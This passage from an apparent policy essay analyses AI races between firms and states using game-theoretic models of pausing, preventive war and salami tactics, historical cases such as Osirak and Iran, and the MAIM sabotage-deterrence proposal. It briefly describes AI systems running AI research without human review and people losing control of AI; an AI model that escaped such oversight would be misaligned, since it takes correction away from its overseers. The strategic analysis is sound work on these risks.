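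In this model, each firm develops its technology at a steady pace until it stops permanently. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its competitor had just stopped at the same level. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it and want to stop too.

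If news of a stop instead arrives after a random delay, the firm that stopped falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 time units.

When detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each wants to stop second so that it ends up with slightly better technology. Both therefore go somewhat too far while waiting for the other to stop. Under certain conditions on profits and risk, the average excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

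Distrust makes matters worse. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops alone is too likely to achieve nothing. At intermediate levels of trust, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the maximum probability of this falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

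Faster detection can hurt firms with little trust in each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, profits that continue safely forever are worth 10 times the current profit rate. Racing forever is worth only 1.18, because disaster is likely to come soon, and stopping alone against a firm that never stops is worth 0.74. Suppose the odds that the other firm is rational are 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. A firm can then compare four courses of action:

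| Average delay in noticing a stop | Stop at an agreed moment | Continue until the other's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope the other follows | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the delay is 3.3, a firm that expects its rational competitor to stop at the agreed moment does best to stop too, because waiting for confirmation would expose it to a high risk of disaster for a long time. When the delay is 1, confirmation comes sooner, so each firm prefers to wait and neither stops. Neither gains by stopping first, because the other still takes too long to notice. When the delay is 0.5, stopping first is slightly better than never stopping, so restraint becomes possible again.

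At this level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3. Even instant detection wouldn't guarantee success. The maximum probability that two rational firms race forever would still be about 30%.

The two papers therefore give different advice about transparency. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster detection helps because a cheat has less time to build a lead. In *Racing to Ruin*, it can also lead a firm to let the other go first. If companies had been about to stop on an agreed date and barely trusted one another, a monitoring scheme that confirms a pause after some delay might be worse than none. This problem would disappear if each company's stop took effect only when inspectors had confirmed that the other was ready to stop.

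### Unequal rivals and a plan that ends

Pauses for review are temporary, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* fits a sequenced plan better than *Racing to Ruin* does. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on how far firms go depends on stops being permanent. If firms can resume, the threat of resuming might help sustain earlier stops, but it could also keep a race going beyond the limit.

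Both papers assume that a disaster would ruin everyone. That assumption is reasonable for training a much more capable AI, where one company's mistake might harm the whole world, but it is a poor one for repairing power grid software. If a rival skips its checks and blacks out its own cities, the leader loses very little, and a rival that trusts its own engineers may not expect a blackout at all. The shared risk is low for such tasks, and in the model low risk leads to racing.

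Neither paper includes a result that ends the competition. Pacing is worthwhile because both firms expect to go on earning profits, but a decisive plan may take those profits away from the rival. The rival then gains less from pacing as the leader gets closer to finishing. In the example with a risk of 0.1, pacing is worth 13.33 only if it lasts forever. If the leader's plan will end the rival's profits after nine time units, and the rival can prevent this by racing, pacing until then is worth only about 6.5 to the rival, while racing forever is worth 6.67.

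This supports Critch's point about intentions. A rival that expects to be shut down has much less to lose, and so less reason to be careful, than one that expects to stay in business after the tenth task.

Both papers also assume that the two firms are equally able to make progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which is ahead in developing superintelligence. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. Both race when they are almost level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, but both pause if they consider a catastrophe terrible enough.

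Roussel and colleagues call the situation in between "Subversion". The state in front is likely to win anyway, so it pauses to avoid a catastrophe. The other state is less worried about catastrophe and sees the pause as its chance to overtake. This is very close to the running example, in which the leader's caution allows the rival to win. The leader therefore needs the rival to fear unreviewed AI too, and evidence from the leader's reviews might help to persuade it.

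A rival may also be too far behind for any of this to matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, if the less advanced state is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile, it doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. In the running example, a rival that starts 26 weeks late would take all the risks of unchecked work and gain nothing.

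## Why a rival might attack before the plan is finished, and why small steps might not provoke it

A rival that can neither copy the leader's results nor overtake it may try to stop the plan with a preventive attack, which is the use of sabotage or force against a project before it changes the balance of power. War does both sides great harm, so two governments that understand their situation should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have identified several reasons they might fail, and one applies directly to a leader whose power grows task by task.

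### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 10% of its value. Each state can expect 45 from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split, which gives each 50. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that rational states miss such bargains mainly for two reasons.

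States know more about their own strength than their opponents do, and they have reason to bluff. Before war broke out in 1904, Russia made no real concessions to Japan because it underestimated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

The other reason is the commitment problem. A rising state and a declining state would both like a deal in which the rising state promises not to exploit its future strength. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't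 expect an invasion. For example, Iraq was never going to invade the United States after conquering Kuwait, but it might have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard with the United States.

A leader carrying out a sequenced plan is in the rising state's position. It can promise that the tenth task will be harmless, but once the ninth is finished, nobody can make it keep that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

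### How large the shift has to be

Most shifts in power don't cause wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition under which a shift is large and fast enough to cause one.

Suppose the leader and the rival share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would destroy 10% of all future benefits, and the winner would take the rest. The leader now has a 40% chance of winning, so it can expect 36 a year from fighting and the rival can expect 54. Peace would give them 10 a year more to share.

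Now suppose that a single task will raise the leader's chance of winning to 70%. Afterwards the leader could get 63 by fighting and would not settle for less, so it can credibly promise the rival at most 37. The rival can get 54 by fighting now. Even if the leader gave the rival everything until the task was complete, those few weeks would not make up for the later loss, so the rival attacks.

If ten tasks each add three percentage points instead, the first raises what the leader could get by fighting only from 36 to 38.7. The leader can then offer the rival up to 61.3, more than the 54 the rival could get by fighting, so a bargain worth accepting is still possible.

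| | Rise in the leader's chance of winning | Rise in what it could get by fighting | What peace saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large task | 30 points | 27 | 10 |
| Each of ten small tasks | 3 points | 2.7 | 10 |

Powell's condition compares the last two columns. Bargaining breaks down if what the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one round to the next, by more than both sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ, then states that care enough about the future will fight when Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d. If d is 0.1, they will fight when that chance rises by more than about 11 percentage points.

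The threshold falls when war would destroy less. If the rival could stop the plan with an attack that destroyed only 2% of the benefits, the threshold would be about two points, and each of the ten small tasks would exceed it.

### Salami tactics

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for taking something in slices so thin that no single slice is worth a fight. His example was a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never finds the right moment to object.

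Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out when one state can gradually take territory from another without provoking a war. In his model, the first state repeatedly takes some territory, and the second either accepts the loss or goes to war. Territory also provides military strength, so each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Even though the second state can foresee further losses, there is no war if the first state can take any amount it likes and small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength. Under these conditions, the first state always takes just enough to leave the second indifferent between accepting and fighting.

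The slices can be very thin. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice is c × (1 − δ)², where c is the second state's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose a round lasts five weeks, a war costs as much as the whole territory yields in a year, and the state values benefits 10% less for each year of delay. Each slice is then about 0.1% of the territory, and gaining 30 percentage points of the territory takes about 27 years.

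Whether the slicing stops depends on how much strength each slice adds. If ten more percentage points of territory add only five points to the chance of winning, with the same numbers the first state's share settles at about 71%. If they add 15 points, a first state that starts with half eventually takes everything. An AI plan in which each result makes the next one much more powerful is closer to the second case.

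Many bounded AI tasks look harmless, which gives them another advantage over seizures of land. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from doing something apparently harmless. They add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. If a government wouldn't go to war over superintelligence, it is even less likely to do so over a bounded task such as repairing a power grid.

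### A rival that can see the end

The table compares the rival's options only one task ahead. A rival that knows the whole plan can compare fighting now with living under the final result. In the example, fighting now is worth 54 a year, and the leader can promise no more than 37 a year once all ten tasks are complete. Dividing the work changes neither number. If the plan takes 50 weeks and the rival discounts the future by 10% a year, it should attack.

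Krainin (2015) extended Powell's analysis over longer periods and found that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay. This doesn't contradict Powell, whose condition is enough to cause war but isn't necessary for it.

This is also consistent with Fearon's result about slices. In his model, the state that takes territory slows down when its opponent cares more about the future. But the work and the reviews fix the leader's schedule, and the leader gains 30 points in 50 weeks, about 28 times as fast as in the territorial example. To avoid a war by taking small slices, the leader would have to stretch the plan over decades.

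The rival's incentive to attack is strongest at the beginning. After seven of the ten tasks, its chance of winning has fallen to 39%, so it can expect only 35.1 from a war, less than the 37 it could keep in peace. A leader that reaches this point without alarming the rival is fairly safe from attack.

So small steps protect the leader mainly when the rival is unsure where they lead. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, accepted after Germany annexed Austria that this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he didn't want to rush to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping one would satisfy Hitler. When he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. This better information about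 where his steps were leading made war more likely.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws a similar conclusion about a national project to build superintelligence. If other states see early on that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, they can intervene before it does. They may judge that a limited attack, perhaps a cyberattack, would not lead to nuclear war. The paper describes three ways a project could avoid this danger: its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, might not know about the project, or might think they can win the race themselves. A long, visible plan can rely for a while on rivals not understanding what it means, but each completed task makes that less likely to last.

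### Jumps and concessions

The tasks in a real plan would not all add the same amount of power. Suppose nine of the ten add one point each and the other adds 21, perhaps because it lets the leader track a rival's missile submarines. The average is still three points, but the large step is well over the 11-point threshold. A rival that foresees that step has reason to attack just before it.

Fearon's 1996 paper illustrates the same problem with a river or a mountain range. A state might quite safely give up land up to the river, but losing the first piece beyond it exposes the capital. Both states would be better off if the other state could promise to stop there, but it can't. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause war if the states care enough about the future. Powell thinks this result depends on how the model treats the costs of war. Fearon counts war as a one-time cost, which becomes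 negligible beside a long enough future. If war instead destroys a share of all future benefits, only a fairly large jump causes war. When that share is 10%, the jump must be at least 11 points.

An advantage from attacking first has a similar effect to a jump, because a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. In the example, no settlement is stable if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself. He notes that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

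Powell's argument also assumes that the rising side makes concessions to avoid an attack while it is still weak. In the example with ten small tasks, even if the leader gave the rival all the benefits until the plan was complete, the rival would still attack unless the plan took about three years or more. If the leader gave up nothing and the rival kept receiving 60 a year, the plan would have to take nearly 13 years to prevent an attack. Leaders of AI projects seldom offer rivals anything, and many of the obvious offers, such as chips or access to the best models, would help the rival catch up.

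A long plan can also give a rival a reason to attack by forcing it to keep spending on deterrence. If the rival had to spend more than six of its 60 a year indefinitely to deter the leader, it would be left with less than the 54 it could expect from fighting, even if the leader's power never grew. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or to some form of dictatorship.

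### Programmes that rivals can't see clearly

In the examples so far, the leader's power grows whatever anyone does. But a state chooses whether to start a weapons programme, and an AI company chooses whether to order the next task. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) examines such choices. If an opponent would clearly see the decision and respond with war, the state has no reason to start, so the threat of attack keeps the peace. If the opponent might miss the programme, the state may be tempted to complete it in secret, and the opponent may attack on suspicion alone.

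In an invented example, the leader spends 3 on a programme that is worth 30 if it succeeds. An attack stops the programme and the leader loses a further 20. The rival loses 30 if the programme succeeds and 10 if it attacks, so it always attacks a programme it has discovered. If the rival never attacks without evidence, the leader does better not to start the programme if the chance of discovery is more than 54%.

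When the chance of discovery is 50%, the threat no longer deters the leader. In equilibrium, the leader starts a programme half the time, and a rival that finds nothing attacks anyway 40% of the time. The two go to war in 55% of cases, and two-thirds of the attacks made without evidence hit a leader that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro's historical case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which removed a government that no longer had an active nuclear weapons programme.

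The more steps a plan has, the harder it is to keep the chance of discovery below the level that would deter the leader from starting. If each of ten tasks has an independent 10% chance of revealing the plan's purpose, the chance that at least one reveals it is 65%. In the example, a leader that expected this would not start. The result would be different if most of the discoveries came near the end, when a rival's attack might be too late.

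### The German navy, 1898–1914

Germany made its naval plans public in laws of 1898 and 1900, which set the number of battleships, eventually 38, and a steady rate of building over nearly two decades. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. He knew that Germany would first have to pass through what he called a "danger zone", in which the fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. German officers remembered that Britain had attacked neutral Copenhagen in 1807 and carried off the Danish fleet.

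British officials could read Germany's naval laws and count its ships. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, told the cabinet that the new German fleet seemed designed for a war with Britain. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, later suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the fleet, as it had once seized Denmark's, but the king told him he must be mad.

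Britain never made the attack, partly because it had a less drastic way to respond. It brought ships back to home waters, settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, and built faster than Germany. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had to redesign its battleships and widen the Kiel Canal, and the canal work took until the summer of 1914. By then Britain had 29 ships of the new kind and Germany had 17. Even without an attack, Tirpitz failed to get the fleet out of the danger zone before money for the army took priority.

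The case supports the idea that a rival tolerates small steps, but it may do so because it can cancel them out. Germany was less patient with Russia's growth. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise, though they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. They did not think they could outbuild Russia, whose army was due to complete a large expansion by 1917. Levy adds that even a limited shift in power can provoke military action, because it weakens the stronger state's bargaining position.

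### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s, Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France. The sale was public, and international inspectors visited the site near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

Saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli agents, damaged parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor in a French warehouse in April 1979. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980 with little effect. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. The timing fits the theory that large, sudden changes can provoke a rival to attack beforehand. Once the reactor was running, an attack could have spread radioactive material around Baghdad, so the potential harm from attacking would have risen sharply on its first day of operation.

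Israel's attack ended the Osirak project but may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq had not yet committed to a weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein secretly started a much larger programme based on enriching uranium. Foreign governments missed most of it until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had come much closer to a bomb than they had thought. The attack had replaced a visible programme with a hidden one, which is more dangerous in Debs and Monteiro's theory.

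### Iran, 2002–2026

Iran's programme is the closest of the three to a sequenced plan. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and for most of the next two decades inspectors reported on Iran's progress several times a year. Iran first enriched uranium to less than 5%, enough for power stations, then to 20% in 2010 and to 60% in 2021. Weapons usually need about 90%. Each level had some civilian explanation, even if it was weak.

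In 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to define which step in Iran's nuclear program would be too large to tolerate. At the United Nations, he drew a red line across a cartoon bomb to mark the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran then converted part of its stock into another form and stayed below the line.

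Iran's opponents did act before 2025, but without open war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009, but the plant's total output continued to grow. A 2015 agreement probably achieved more. While it was in force, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2024 American officials estimated the time at a week or two.

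Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck its three main nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. But it had been enriching to that level for four years, and American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that it was not building a weapon, though Israel said it had evidence of recent work on one. An attack had clearly become less dangerous for Israel, which during 2024 had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally Iran relied on to retaliate. In Powell's terms, the threshold for attacking falls when war would do the attacker less harm, so a step that was once too small to fight over can become large enough.

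Estimates of the delay differ widely. An early report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months, and in July the Pentagon said one to two years. The strikes wrecked the enrichment plants, but Iran then restricted inspections. For the rest of 2025, inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium was, so nobody outside Iran could confidently estimate how long it would need to build a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire.

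## Threatened sabotage of AI projects

Some researchers expect states to treat one another's most advanced AI projects much as Israel and the United States treated Iran's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring ruinous retaliation. This is the threat of sabotage that Arnold criticised.

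### Why states would sabotage a rival's project

The argument starts from the danger that one state's much more powerful AI would pose to other states. A state that controls such an AI might quickly invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing where every missile submarine is. If the state loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

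Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a small lead could become an overwhelming one.

They also argue that sabotage is much easier than defence. Large data centres stand above ground, where missiles can reach them. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Before the site opened, rivals could interfere with construction or threaten something else the state valued.

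The mildest possible response is espionage, followed by covert sabotage that makes a project fail or perform badly. More severe responses are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work without this knowledge, because a project is a poor investment if its owners expect sabotage, whoever the saboteur is. But they also expect early acts of sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. A failure that looks like an ordinary software fault can't serve as a warning. Anonymous sabotage may delay a project without its owners learning what their rivals want them to stop.

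### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They argue that it needs no treaty, since states only have to recognise that they can sabotage one another. They also recommend building on it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people can accept the prediction and reject the advice.

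For simplicity, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

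These estimates are personal judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, 15%. Even 39% is much too low to call MAIM the default. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

The recommendations aim to make the standoff less likely to turn into a war. States would tell one another in advance which kinds of project would lead to which responses. They would keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists, and prepare cyberattacks so that they needn't resort to missiles. They would also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

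Inspections would help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect code on site and report only whether the owner was complying, which would protect commercial secrets. They intend the standoff to give states time and a reason to develop better ways of checking on one another, not to last for decades.

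To follow this advice, the leader would have to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that a government that wanted MAIM to work might choose not to give its AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would be less tempted to use missiles. That would be a serious drawback for a sequenced plan, because a rival that can get into the leader's computers to sabotage a task can probably also steal the result and use it to catch up.

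The value of the bargain depends partly on the alternatives. Delaney compares a nuclear war that began with sabotage, a long joint slowdown by China and the United States, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. People who think safety research needs many more years may accept some risk of war to gain that time, while those who think the research is nearly finished, or that nuclear war would be by far the worst outcome, may not.

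### What rivals could do during the reviews

A sequenced plan gives rivals time to escalate gradually. In the running example, the leader's AI finishes the sixth task in week 28. If the rival hears of this four weeks later and begins to worry, it has 13 weeks before the leader orders the tenth task. The leader will complete three more reviews in that time. The rival can make a demand, see whether the leader orders another task, and then decide whether to do something harsher.

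Without these pauses for review, a leader with fast AI might finish before the rival had time to make a threat. The pauses let the leader stop when a rival objects, which makes war by misunderstanding less likely, but they also let the rival insist that the leader stop.

Sabotage can help a rival even if it only delays the leader's plan. Without sabotage, the rival that starts 26 weeks late would finish six weeks after the leader. If it covertly spoiled a week's work in each of seven of the ten tasks, it would finish a week before the leader. Delaney thinks a state that attacked a competitor's AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke a severe response, so a rival trying to overtake the leader this way would have good reason to hide the sabotage.

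The reviews offer some protection against this, because people who check each result may find the damage before the next task builds on it. In a continuous project, it might spread for months. But reviewers won't always recognise the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training an AI model is unpredictable enough to hide some sabotage. Reviewers who find a weak result could also spend weeks looking for a saboteur when the cause was bad luck.

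### Which steps could be red lines

A red line is a step that a state has warned its rivals not to take. It works best if the state that gave the warning can see the step in time to respond, and if both sides understand why the step matters. Most bounded tasks fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Step by the leader | Could a rival see it in time? | Would its meaning be clear? |
|---|---|---|
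| Repairing power grid software | Yes, once power companies install it | No, because it protects the public |
| Adding chips to large data centres | Usually | No, because ordinary business needs them too |
| Leaving AI research entirely to AI | Only with spies or inspectors | Fairly clear, but automation is gradual |
| Burying a large data centre | Yes, because construction takes years | Fairly clear, but it could be for protection |
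| Learning to track missile submarines | Perhaps only when the sensors are in place | Yes |
| Disabling rivals' AI chips | No | Yes |

The most visible steps tend to be the hardest to interpret. Delaney warns that a leader could exploit this with salami tactics, increasing its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never saw a sudden change that called for action.

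Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics who said that MAIM had no red lines by pointing to intelligence recursion. They say sabotage is clearly justified if a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without people. A sequenced plan would not cross this line as long as people really reviewed each result and chose the next task. But a leader under pressure to win a race might shorten its reviews, let AI predict what the reviewers would say, or drop the reviews. Each change would bring the plan closer to intelligence recursion, and rivals could not see the difference from outside.

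Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if there were no risk of that happening.

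These comparisons help less than they seem to, because a state can easily obey even a vague rule against attacking power grids by not attacking any. To be sure of obeying a vague rule against dangerous AI progress, an AI leader would have to give up most AI progress, so it has to guess which tasks its rivals will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, and they want governments to keep discussing specific developments. For a sequenced plan, the most useful discussions would be about the few tasks that threaten nuclear forces or remove people from AI research.

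### Why a leader might carry on anyway

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted that even a believable threat would stop a determined state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by abandoning an AI project as by having a rival sabotage it, because the project is gone either way. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly objected that if the only punishment for continuing is that the leader may have to stop, the leader might as well continue and hope it won't have to.

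A simple game shows how much extra harm the threat needs. Suppose stopping now is worth 50 to the leader and completing the plan is worth 100. Ten tasks remain, each with a 15% chance of sabotage that ends the plan, so the leader has about a 20% chance of finishing. If sabotage still leaves the leader with 50, continuing is worth about 60 on average, so the leader continues.

To make stopping the better choice, the sabotage would have to do at least 12.5 worth of additional damage, perhaps by destroying expensive chips. The leader also keeps whatever it finishes before the sabotage, so if it expects to complete tasks worth another 4 first, the additional damage must be at least 16.5. These kept gains weaken threats against a sequenced plan more than threats against a single training run that produces nothing until the end, because a saboteur can't easily undo repairs that millions of computers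 have already installed.

Mild sabotage is therefore a weak threat, while sabotage harsh enough to deter is more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't give up. Rivals can direct their threats at the riskiest methods, such as intelligence recursion, and so push the leader towards safer ones. The leader would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, rivals would have strong evidence of what it wanted.

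The game suggests that rivals can more realistically steer the leader than stop it. If the leader could achieve most of its goal by a method that rivals had promised to tolerate, it would have much less to gain from the forbidden one. But the rivals would have to keep that promise, because a leader that expects sabotage whichever method it uses will choose the quickest.

### Escalation

The RAND researchers also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. They respond to the warning about mistaken attacks as they did to Arnold, saying that the danger comes from the race itself, and add that their measures would reduce it.

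The proposed measures would probably reduce the danger if governments adopted all of them. But states can prepare cyberattacks alone and in secret, while inspections require cooperation, so a partial version of MAIM might involve plenty of sabotage and very little inspection.

Delaney expects fear of escalation to deter China from sabotage. AI data centres also support the economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as much broader than China intended. The United States could also promise in advance to retaliate severely. It might not believe Chinese threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

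Powell's condition shows how much this fear matters. An attack that destroyed only 2% of future benefits would be worth making to stop any of the ten three-point tasks. If the attack also had a 5% chance of starting a war that destroyed half of all future benefits, the threshold for attacking would rise from about two percentage points to nearly five. An attack would then be worth making to stop a single 21-point task, but not to stop any of the three-point tasks.

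Rendall and colleagues examined preventive attacks in their October 2026 paper on the three risks of an AI race: that the other side wins, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI. They doubt that states would fight over apparently harmless activity. They also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage to a rival's AI programme, or whether any attack could eliminate it.

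But they don't rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if the alternative was letting a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Most bounded tasks don't provide such an obvious trigger. They add that an AI race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

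Secret cyberattacks are also dangerous because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent has already compromised its systems, and both sides might then expect to win. Covert sabotage appeals to states because it seems less provocative than a missile strike, but its secrecy could make war more likely.

### Speed and nuclear weapons

MAIM also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time. If it is too slow, China may expect to keep up by copying or stealing American work, and the United States never gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months or years lies between these extremes. The running example's 50 weeks fall in this range, although a leader could progress too fast for it by dropping its reviews.

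Abecassis suggested that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too little time for a red line to work. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unlikely, but say that if he is right, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a larger safety margin. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but it would also forbid more harmless work, giving the leader more reason to reject it.

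China might also be watching for the wrong thing. According to Delaney, influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might put their effort into other kinds of AI and be surprised by an American success. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the danger as American ones. They also think opinion can change quickly, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

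Chinese leaders have less reason to attack American data centres if they trust their nuclear deterrent, and an attack would be dangerous because the United States also has nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese warhead before China reacted. Military communications can be kept off outside networks, and an American attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still leave China able to destroy American cities.

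Even a leader able to dominate China might decide against it, because it could lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth and still risk some of its cities. But China would have to rely on that decision indefinitely, and Delaney finds it hard to think of a promise that would bind the United States once it had such an advantage. He mentions training American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept the restriction.

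### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres have recently become military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, as AWS confirmed in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). The attacks disrupted banks, payments and ride-hailing in the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* notes that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month.

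In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and another Amazon site in Bahrain. They said they were responding to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Analysts cited by Kahn saw the March attacks as a sign of AI's growing strategic role (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). That may explain why data centres make attractive targets, but it doesn't show that Iran wanted to slow AI development.

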